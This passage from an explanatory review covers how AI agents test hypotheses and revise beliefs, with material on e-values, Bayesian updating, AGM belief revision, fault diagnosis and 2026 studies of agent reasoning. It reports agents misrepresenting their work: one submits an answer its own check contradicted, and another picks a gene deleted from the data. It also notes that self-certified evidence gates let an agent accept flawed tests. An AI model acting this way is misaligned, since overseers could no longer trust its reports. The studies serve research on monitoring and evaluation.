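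Agents also make honest mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 tasks, drawn from published analyses and teaching materials, in which an agent must choose a statistical test and report a p-value. On the easier tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 92.9% of the time, but it reached the right conclusion with a p-value close to the reference only 64.7% of the time. On the harder tasks, the figures were 58.3% and 30.5%. In one case, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in a cancer dataset but still used a method that those values distort, and it reported an effect that a more suitable test did not find.

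Miao and colleagues trained a much smaller model on synthetic tasks with known answers. Its p-values were roughly as accurate as GPT-5.4's on the easier tasks and slightly more accurate on the harder ones, at 33.0%. These figures show that a central assumption of POPPER often fails. They don't directly give a false positive rate, because an inaccurate p-value can be too high as well as too low.

### Error rates, power and nine experts

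To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that the relationships in question disappeared. To measure power, the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts, they used the original data. One benchmark, DiscoveryBench, covers six fields including sociology and economics. The other two concern genes that regulate interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, another immune signalling protein. The table gives false positives, which should not exceed 10%, followed by power:

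| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| ReAct agent | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine independent p-values, but it doesn't account for dependence between tests or for stopping early. The relevance check mattered even more for the gene hypotheses, but it is far from perfect. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human reviewers gave that rating to 77%.

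POPPER's false positive rate on DiscoveryBench is 10.3%, slightly above the limit, but Huang and colleagues accept it because it is within one standard deviation. Three of the other models they tried fail that benchmark by the same standard: Claude Haiku 3.5 (23.0%), Llama 3.3 (14.7%) and GPT-4o (14.3%). On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, Claude Haiku 3.5 had a false positive rate of 78%. The main results use Claude Sonnet 3.5, and all these models date from 2024.

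Shuffling the data probably makes the measured error rates too low. It removes the relationship the hypothesis predicts, but also real relationships that have nothing to do with the hypothesis, such as the one between LCP2 and immune tissue. In real data those relationships are still present, so an irrelevant test can detect one of them and its result can be mistaken for support.

Huang and colleagues also examined 128 failed runs, using a language model to classify the causes and checking a sample by hand. The most common problem was a misinterpreted p-value (35.9% of runs), followed by ineffective tests (28.1%) and tests that the hypothesis didn't imply (17.2%).

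To compare POPPER with people, the study had nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each evaluate two interleukin-2 hypotheses using the same data. They could look up coding and statistical questions, but not the answer. The study found no significant difference between their results and POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. But only nine of the 18 tasks measured false positives, and the other nine measured power. Even someone who made no errors on nine null hypotheses could have a true error rate of 28%, so the study could have missed a large difference.

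Even with a 10% false-positive rate, most of the hypotheses an agent accepts can be false. Suppose it proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With 60% power, POPPER would accept 6 true ones and 9 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest dividing the allowed error rate, α, by the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, the combined e-value needed to accept one would rise from 10 to 1,000.

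Fa and Culjak object that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases, although POPPER's description allows for physical experiments. More analysis of the same data can't decide between explanations that fit those data equally well. The operations agent has an advantage here because it can change the pool and observe what happens.

### Evidence against the agent's own belief

To decide that a prediction has failed, an agent needs a test in which the null hypothesis is its own belief. The probabilities from the pool example already provide one. Dividing the probability of a result if the belief is false by its probability if the belief is true gives an e-value against the belief:

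| Response time | If the pool is not the cause | If it is | e-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 500 ms | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 500 to 650 ms | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| Above 650 ms | 0.70 | 0.03 | 23.3 |

If the belief is true, the average is 0.90 × 0.22 + 0.07 × 1.4 + 0.03 × 23.3, which equals 1 apart from rounding. The 780 ms reading gives 23.3, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for rejecting the belief at α = 0.05. A second reading a minute later would add little evidence, because both readings will be slow if the pool is still too small after doubling. Multiplying 23.3 by itself would therefore count the same evidence twice.

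*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) recommends designing e-values directly, because those converted from p-values are usually weaker. But their guarantee against false positives holds only if the probabilities assigned under the belief are right. When Huang and colleagues had a language model estimate likelihood ratios instead of converting p-values as POPPER does, the false positive rate was 15.2% and 18.0% on two benchmarks and 1.6% on the third. Probabilities estimated from past incidents would be safer than a model's guesses.

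Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio from past runs. Their system monitors an agent as it works and tests the null hypothesis that the run will succeed. After each step, another model, the verifier, scores the agent's progress. The system then computes

M = P(scores so far | the run fails) / P(scores so far | the run succeeds),

using a few hundred earlier runs with known outcomes. If the ratio were exact, an alarm at M = 1/α would guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α. Because it is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit differently. They record the highest ratio that each successful past run reached, and choose a limit that few of those runs exceeded.

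They compared four rules on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a limit from theory | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a limit from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with a limit from past runs | 31% | 78% |

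Setting the limit from past runs controlled the false alarms, and using the ratio caught more than twice as many failures as using the score alone. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping suspicious runs early cut token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The guarantee applies to new runs that resemble the earlier ones. If the agent, the verifier or the type of task changes, the harness needs new runs with known outcomes to reset the limit.

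## Revising beliefs after a failed prediction

The 780 ms reading showed that the agent's prediction was wrong. The agent has to work out whether the error came from its belief that the pool is too small, and how much to lower its confidence in that belief. It can use an e-value to decide whether to reject the belief at a chosen error rate, but not to calculate how probable the belief still is.

### Bayes' rule and the connection pool

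Bayes' rule gives the probability of a belief B after an observation o:

P(B | o) = P(o | B) · P(B) / [P(o | B) · P(B) + P(o | not B) · P(not B)].

Here P(o | B) is the probability of the observation if the belief is true. The agent started at 0.6. It gave a response time above 500 ms a probability of 0.1 if the pool was the cause and 0.8 if it was not, so its new probability is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16.

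The combined probability of all other causes rises from 0.40 to 0.84. Suppose the agent had divided that 0.40 into 0.25 for a slow query and 0.15 for an overloaded disk. If both made a slow reading equally likely, their probabilities would rise to 0.53 and 0.32. The ratio between them stays the same, so the agent needs a different test to tell them apart.

With the three bands from the earlier table, a reading above 650 ms lowers the belief further, to 0.06, because the calculation uses more of the information in the reading.

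Code can do this arithmetic, but it should keep every belief strictly between 0 and 1, because no observation can change a belief stored at exactly 0 or 1. The harness should also record which observations it has used, since applying the rule twice to the same reading would lower the belief to 0.02.

### Adding and removing statements

Many agents store beliefs as plain statements without probabilities. The standard theory of how to revise such a set is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model treats an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows logically from it. Expansion (+) adds a statement, and contraction (÷) removes one, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision (∗) adds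 a statement p and keeps the set consistent. It does so by first removing the opposite of p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Six basic postulates constrain revision:

- Closure: the new set contains all its logical consequences.
- Success: it contains p.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing beyond what K and p together imply.
- Vacuity: if p doesn't contradict K, the agent only adds p and its consequences.
- Consistency: the new set is consistent unless p contradicts itself.
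- Extensionality: two logically equivalent inputs give the same result.

Suppose the agent believes that the pool is too small, that doubling a pool that is too small brings the response time below 500 ms, and that it has doubled the pool. Together, these beliefs imply a response time below 500 ms. When the agent learns that the response is still slow, it has to give up at least one of them, and the postulates don't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and giving up the least useful. General laws usually outrank single facts, so the agent would keep its rule about pools and drop its belief that this pool is too small.

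The model is meant to change as little as possible, but its postulates only partly enforce this. The encyclopedia describes an operation that satisfies every postulate but discards all old beliefs whenever a new statement contradicts any of them. An agent built this way could forget everything it knew about the web service after one surprising reading. Later versions therefore add conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new statement.

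The success postulate is also risky for an agent with unreliable sensors, because the agent must believe every input. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, lists this requirement among the main criticisms of the model. A variant called semi-revision accepts a contradicting input only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Another main criticism in the survey is that the original postulates don't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones.

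How an agent revises its beliefs also depends on which ones it holds in their own right and which it derived from others. Suppose two agents both believe that the pool is too small and that checkout errors will stop once it is larger. One has stored the prediction about errors as a separate entry. The other derives it from a stored rule that the errors will stop if, and only if, the pool was too small. When both learn that the pool was large enough, the first agent still expects the errors to stop, but the second expects them to continue. An agent that writes conclusions in its notes without the reasons for them behaves like the first.

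*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, a system that repairs logical inconsistencies in a language model's beliefs. REFLEX collects the model's true-or-false beliefs about a question and the rules connecting them, then uses a solver to find which beliefs to flip to minimize inconsistency. The resulting beliefs can still be false, even if they are consistent.

### A wrong belief or a changed world

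*Belief Change in the Presence of Actions and Observations* (Hunter, 2006) gives an example of why an agent needs to know when a statement was true. John and Mary always arrive at parties together, but John tends to leave early. Bill thinks everyone is there. If someone tells him that John has just left, he should still believe that Mary is at the party. If someone tells him that John isn't there yet, he should conclude that Mary isn't either. Logicians call the response to a changed world "update" and the correction of a mistaken belief "revision".

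Suppose the waiting-time metric showed requests queuing for a connection at 10:00 and none at 11:00. An agent that treats the new reading as grounds for revision decides that the earlier reading was wrong and the pool was never a problem. An agent that treats it as an update decides that the queue has cleared, perhaps because traffic fell, and expects it to return when traffic rises. Storing a time with each belief prevents some of this confusion, since "requests were waiting at 10:00" and "no requests were waiting at 11:00" don't contradict each other.

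The agent still has to decide what changed. In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, Boutilier (1994) has the agent look for the most plausible event that could have caused the observation, then predict its other effects. If a delivery truck is late and snow is the most likely reason, other trucks on the same road should be late too. If one of them arrives on time, snow is no longer a plausible explanation. Similarly, if the agent attributes the 780 ms reading to a surge in traffic, it can check whether the request count rose. The method depends on a sensible ranking of events, and *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) warns that the standard theory of update rests on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

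Sometimes the agent's own action is in doubt. In another of Hunter's examples, John turns off his headlights at work and someone later tells him they are on. Either he failed to turn them off or the report is wrong, and he can't decide which by handling each event separately as it arrives. Claßen and Delgrande, in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, distinguish the action an agent attempted from the one that occurred. Their agent gives each possible history a plausibility rank. If a light sensor reports "off" and then "on" twice, the agent keeps all three readings on record but may conclude that the light was on throughout and the first reading was faulty.

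### Which assumption to blame

The pool prediction didn't follow from the agent's belief alone. It also required several things to go as expected:

| Suspect | What the prediction assumed | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | The pool was too small | Waiting-time metric from before the change |
| Background assumptions | Traffic stayed about the same, and the database server coped with more connections | Request counts and server load |
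| Execution | The service was using the new setting | Pool size reported by the running service |
| Measurement | The monitoring system measured the right service at the right time | Timed test requests |

A failed prediction shows that some part of such a bundle is wrong, but not which part. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this problem for scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all claims to knowledge. The agent's record already rules out one possible error, because the running service reported a maximum of 100 connections.

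Bayes' rule can distribute the blame. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, considers cases where evidence bears on several hypotheses only in combination, and calculates how the probability of each should change. For the pool, suppose the agent is 95% sure that all the other assumptions in the table hold, whether or not the pool is too small. If the belief is true, a slow reading has a probability of 0.06 when those assumptions hold and 0.86 when they don't, which averages to the original 0.1. If the belief is false, the probability is 0.8 either way. The same slow reading then has different effects depending on how confident the agent was in its belief:

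| | Belief about the pool | Other assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent starts at 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.16 | 0.95 → 0.89 |
| Agent starts at 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.95 → 0.68 |

The less certain agent attributes the failure mostly to its belief, while the confident one comes to doubt its set-up about as much as its belief. The confident agent's response is reasonable if its 0.95 confidence rested on good evidence, but an overconfident agent can use the same arithmetic to explain away its failures.

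Philosophers disagree about whether such calculations solve the problem. *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard version begs the question and offers another Bayesian solution. Deborah Mayo argues that the Bayesian approach doesn't settle which hypothesis to blame, and that scientists settle this by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. An operations agent can often do the same, since it can look up a request count in seconds.

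Separate tests also guard against convenient excuses for a failed prediction. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Le Verrier also tried to explain Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet, called Vulcan (Gershman, 2019). Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

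### Finding the fault by diagnosis

Engineers who repair circuits face the same problem, and they developed a systematic way to narrow down which components might be faulty. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program, the General Diagnostic Engine, that needs only a model of how each component behaves when working correctly.

Their example circuit has three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). With the given inputs, each multiplier should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does output 12, but A1 outputs 10.

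The program first looks for conflicts, which are sets of components that can't all be working. The output of 10 means that A1, M1 and M2 form a conflict. The correct output of 12 reveals another, made up of A1, A2, M1 and M3. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have produced 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should output 4 + 6 = 10, but it output 12.

A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) calls this the hitting-set property. The minimal diagnoses here are A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 with M2, and M2 with M3. Kernel contraction, a version of the AGM operation for sets of stored statements, uses the same idea. It finds every minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted statement and removes at least one belief from each.

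The program then chooses the measurement that should leave the least entropy on average, which is the same as the highest expected information gain. If each component fails 1% of the time, A1 and M1 each have a 0.478 probability of being the only faulty component. The best next measurement is the output of M1, because it helps distinguish between these two possibilities. The output is 6, the correct value, so the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 0.942.

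De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a diagnosis reaches a probability threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. In this example, stopping at 0.9 would have given the wrong diagnosis, because the real faults, in M2 and A2, cancelled each other out at A2's output. Measuring M2's output, which was 4, revealed the first fault. Measuring M3's output brought the probability of the correct pair to 0.970.

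In the connection pool example, the slow reading gives a conflict containing all the assumptions in the table of suspects. Suppose the agent then finds that hardly any requests were waiting before the change. This gives a smaller conflict, containing only the belief that the pool was too small and the assumption that the waiting-time metric is accurate. A wrong belief about the pool is the only single fault that explains both observations. If that belief is right, the metric must be wrong and something else must have failed as well.

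The program doesn't fit this example exactly. The pool prediction allowed a 10% chance of a slow reading even if the belief was true, so the conflict is only probable. The program also assumes that measuring doesn't disturb the system, that values stay the same over time and that components fail independently. But traffic to a live service keeps changing, and one fault in the monitoring system could corrupt both the response time and the waiting-time metric.

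### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Language-model agents rarely set out their reasoning in a form that software can analyse like this. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, designed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), a harness that at least makes research agents record each hypothesis and each change of belief. A typical hypothesis goes through these steps:

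1. The agent registers it with an observable prediction, a prior probability and a written reason for that prior.
2. The agent runs a test and attaches the result as evidence for or against the hypothesis, or as inconclusive.
3. The result must pass an evidence gate. For computations and analyses, the agent has to certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. If it doesn't, the registry stores the result but doesn't let the probability change.
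4. The agent states a new probability and explains it, and the registry links the change to the evidence.
5. The agent may mark the hypothesis "supported" only at 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. It marks a hypothesis that it can't test further as "dormant" and gives a reason.
6. The agent may refine a hypothesis into a new version or merge several into one, but only if the originals have a verdict or some evidence attached.

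Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three materials tasks. In each, the agent had to find out which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for a family of compounds, and why. In one task, the agent assigned a prior of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on electron arrangement, and its tests lowered this to 0.14. A refined version began at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. Another hypothesis began at 0.45, rose to 0.83 after two tests, and became part of the agent's final answer. The registry records all of these changes.

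For comparison, a planning agent ran with the same goal, computational tools and language model (GPT-5.5) as the agent using HEP. Each agent ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. With HEP, the agent updated its beliefs 78% of the time after attaching evidence.

Part of this difference comes from the design of the comparison. HEP provides a prompt about handling hypotheses and a tool for changing a probability, and the analysis counts every successful use of that tool as a belief update. The planning agent could only have shown an update in its ordinary text, where another language model had to detect it. The comparison also didn't measure which agent gave better answers.

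Weaker language models made less use of the protocol. The table shows averages over three runs on one of the tasks. A depth of 0 means the agent never refined or merged a hypothesis:

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Maximum depth | Proposed from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 62% |

GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4 mini left 36% open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and carried out computations but never attached any of the results.

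### What the protocol leaves to the agent

HEP records probabilities but doesn't calculate them. In one example from the paper, a hypothesis's probability falls from 0.35 to 0.16 after one piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, this drop is correct only if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. The agent never has to state that ratio, so the harness can't check the change as it could in the pool example.

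*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) also has the model weigh evidence against its prior knowledge. The prompt lists earlier hypotheses with their tested probabilities and instructs the model to rely on this evidence when it is relevant and on its prior knowledge when that is more convincing.

The probabilities an agent assigns to its hypotheses can break the rules of probability. In HEP, hypotheses proposed from scratch had an average prior of 0.35, refined ones 0.70 and merged ones 0.81. But if a merged hypothesis includes all the claims in its parents, it can't be more probable than the least probable parent. A merged hypothesis with the average prior also starts above the threshold for "supported" before the agent has attached any evidence to it.

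The evidence gate depends on the agent's honesty and competence, since the agent certifies its own results. The agent could accept a flawed test that supports its beliefs, or refuse to certify a sound one that contradicts them. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-assessment with automatic checks or an independent auditor. The registry would make an auditor's work easier because it already links each change to its evidence.

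Every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations. The agent may have reserved high priors for hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Giving the agent false hypotheses that it would rate highly could help distinguish these explanations. The agent checked its final rules by predicting the preferred structures of compounds it hadn't examined, but those checks used the same model of atomic forces, so they don't show that the rules hold for real materials.

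### CLIO's doubts about its own tools

Laboratory tests check an agent's beliefs against something outside its software. Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*. Their agent, which Microsoft first called CLIO and has since renamed Discovery, is meant to notice when its own tools or assumptions are failing. It stores its conclusions, including those it later revised, in a "belief-state graph" that it can consult in later rounds.

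The task was to design a molecule for the negative side of a flow battery, which stores energy in liquids. A more negative reduction potential (the voltage at which the molecule takes up electrons) gives the battery a higher voltage. The molecule must also dissolve well and release the electrons again. CLIO had software to predict potential and solubility, but not whether the reaction would reverse properly.

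CLIO at first accepted the predicted potentials. It then noticed that the software predicted −2.0 V for the starting molecule, while CLIO's instructions gave a measured value of about 0.7 V for related compounds. It concluded that the absolute predictions were unreliable, though their ranking might still be useful, and stopped using them to screen candidates.

This conclusion was correct, but it rested partly on an incorrect reference value in the instructions, which was apparently missing a minus sign. The discrepancy could therefore have come from the software, the reference value or both, but in the published excerpts from its log, CLIO identifies only the software as a possible source of error. Later measurements confirmed that the predictions for the main compounds were off by 0.8 to 1.1 V.

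CLIO missed a more obvious failure. Another tool planned a two-step synthesis for the molecule CLIO had chosen, but replaced the molecule's core with a different one. CLIO flagged possible by-products of the reaction but not the substitution. The actual synthesis of the chosen molecule took five steps.

### The failed molecule and its replacement

After CLIO considered 17 candidates over three rounds, chemists made one with a phosphonate group. Its potential was 130 mV more negative than the baseline compound's, but it released its electrons in two overlapping waves, a sign of poor reversibility. None of the prediction tools had predicted this.

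Cheng and colleagues ran three separate analyses with CLIO, which produced three rival explanations. Hydroxide in the solution might be attacking the molecule, the molecule might be rearranging itself, or the phosphonate might be pairing with potassium ions. CLIO proposed a list of tests, and the chemists ran the three it ranked highest:

- Changing the speed of the voltage scan left the ratio of the two waves almost the same, which counted against a slow chemical reaction.
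- Changing the concentration of potassium hydroxide also had little effect, which counted against an attack by hydroxide.
- Replacing potassium with lithium or sodium changed the ratio, which supported ion pairing.

The tests didn't fully settle which explanation was right. The concentration test changed the amount of potassium as well as hydroxide, so its flat result is also hard to reconcile with the pairing explanation, unless pairing was already complete at the lowest concentration. For the ion swap, CLIO's stated rationale was only that some dependence on the ion would support pairing, so a change in either direction would have counted as support. The paper's inventory still lists the rearrangement explanation as open.

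CLIO's next prediction was more specific. If pairing was the cause, replacing the phosphonate with a sulfonate, which binds potassium more weakly, should remove the split. The chemists made that compound, with these results:

| | Baseline | Phosphonate | Sulfonate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted potential (V) | −1.60 | −2.04 | −2.00 |
| Measured potential (V) | −0.762 | −0.895 | −0.854 |
| Peak current ratio (ideally near 1) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
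| Solubility in potassium hydroxide (mM) | 500 | 57.9 | 56.0 |

At low concentration, the split disappeared as predicted, and the new sulfonate kept a 90 mV advantage over the baseline. Its peak current ratio was better than the phosphonate's but below the baseline's, and the sulfonate was much less soluble than the baseline. At higher concentration, a second wave appeared, probably because the molecules clumped together. CLIO had flagged clumping as a possible problem earlier in the campaign. In test cells, the sulfonate lost about 0.4% to 0.6% of its capacity per day, compared with a published 0.74% for the baseline.

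This was a single campaign, and people did much of the work. Chemists chose which compound to make, noticed the split wave and asked CLIO to explain it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that CLIO qualified its explanations partly because they had prompted it to explain, and that it doesn't consistently question its tools.

They also compared CLIO with ExLLM, an evolutionary search program that uses a language model to propose molecules, on a purely numerical version of the task. Without information about the targets, ExLLM's best molecules scored 0.586 on average and CLIO's scored 0.544. With approximate targets, the averages were 0.607 and 0.599. CLIO's ability to treat a predictor as unreliable couldn't help here, because the predictors' output determined the score.

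## How well language models revise their beliefs in practice

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision, and a harness such as the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol can require the agent to record one, but neither ensures that the model's belief actually changes. Several studies from 2026 measured how models respond to evidence against their beliefs. Most found that models held on to those beliefs, but one found that they overreacted to new data.

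### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to test hypotheses about something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contains. The agents used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each in two harnesses, ReAct and a plain loop of tool calls.

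To study the reasoning itself, the researchers turned 626 of the ReAct runs into diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps of each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments. In a second pass, it drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then counted how many diagrams contained certain patterns:

| Pattern in the run | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
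|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence gathered but not used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In one run, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the simulation and submitted the ester as its final answer.

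The 68% counts every run in which the agent left even one observation unused, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. The labelling rules also treat every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. Claude made the most tool calls, so it had the most chances to leave an output unused. The runs behind the 26% include some in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Among Claude's runs, 41 had a revision after contrary evidence and 23 had an unresolved contradiction.

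The labelling model may have exaggerated the problem. It was told to leave out a link when uncertain, and evidence counts as unused when its link is missing. Three experts reviewed 25 of the diagrams and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they were judging what the model had drawn, so their review reveals little about what it had missed. The paper's appendix also gives conflicting revision rates, with 4% and 1% in the text but 41% and 21% in the table. The table's rates fit the overall figure of 26%.

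In a separate analysis of whether agents completed their tasks, the models' reasoning ability, measured with a set of test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses cannot fix the models' reasoning and that developers need to change how they train models. Training on verified forecasts, as ANTE does, is one such change. However, the two harnesses were simple and similar, and neither made the agent predict anything, so the 1.5% shows only that the choice between these two hardly mattered. The models are also old now, and a much newer one scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the Twin harness than without it.

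Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that agents get stuck. The researchers replayed part of an earlier run at the start of a new one and had the agent continue from there. In the two chemical identification domains, replaying a successful run helped only when nearly all of it was included. When agents started with the late steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less on tasks that agents otherwise solved 20% to 80% of the time.

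### Reversing the data behind a question

Researchers can avoid interpreting an agent's reasoning by changing the evidence and checking whether its answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they edited the data files to make three further versions. One shuffled and renamed entries but kept the evidence, one removed the evidence for the correct answer, and one reversed the evidence to support a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

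For one question, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. After the researchers deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data, the agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

A correct answer counts as evidence-grounded if the agent also responds to both changes. When the evidence is missing, it must change its answer or state that the data can't settle the question. When the evidence is reversed, it must switch to the answer that the data now support. The Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy on the original data and 83% without any data, but only 41% by this stricter standard:

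| Agent | Original data | No data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Part of the drop to 41% comes from the multiple-choice format, because an agent that lacks evidence for one answer can still choose it by ruling out the others, as happened with PECAM1. The share of runs that followed reversed data, 61% for the Claude agents, is a better measure of belief revision. A scientist who knows the biology might reasonably distrust data that contradict it, but most agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. When the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, agents still followed them only 67% of the time.

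Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was responsible by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs with the codes, compared with 58% with the names. They were able to analyse the data, so prior knowledge must have overridden it in many of the original runs. The codes also removed other cues from the wording, so prior knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

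Asking another model to judge the runs would not have revealed the problem. Two judges, given the agents' analyses and the original answer key, usually scored a run that didn't follow the reversed data higher than one that did. The agents' own reports were more useful. Agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs that followed the reversed data, but in only 13% of those that kept the old answer. A harness could therefore ask separately for the answer and for how well the data support it, then investigate any answer that the agent doesn't claim is fully supported.

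### Confirmation bias with invented words

Models also resist contrary evidence about things that don't exist, so knowledge of the subject can't fully explain their resistance. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about made-up objects with names such as "Kitylu". The tasks involve rules that hold unless there is an exception. To use a familiar example, a model that learns that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, but withdraw that conclusion if it then learns that Tweety is a penguin.

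After each new fact, the model answers whether the conclusion holds. In the tasks on default rules, it then also labels the fact as strengthening, weakening or not affecting the conclusion. The researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a belief more readily than evidence against it, as

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after contrary facts,

counting only turns on which the model had just answered "yes". A second kind of task concerns properties that a category passes down to its members unless something blocks them. Selected results are:

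| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inherited properties |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

GPT-5.1 answered correctly on default rules after only 3.5% of the contrary facts. Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, almost eliminated the gap in Qwen3-32B. It may not work for every model, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 0.67. The study tested no other reasoning set-ups.

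The gap may reflect a tendency to repeat previous answers rather than a preference for agreeable evidence. A model can repeat its answer after a supporting fact but has to change it after a contrary one, so a model that always repeated itself would have the largest possible gap.

Some models recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion but didn't change their answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the contrary facts as weakening but gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. So an agent that reports a mismatch before revising its beliefs may report it accurately and still not revise them.

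The order of the questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact first, Qwen3-32B's gap without extended thinking rose from 0.67 to 0.82. The share of contrary facts that Gemma-4-31B recognised as weakening the belief fell from 97% to 26%. Asking a model to classify a result before it reconsiders its belief can therefore make both answers worse.

### Over-reaction and the martingale test

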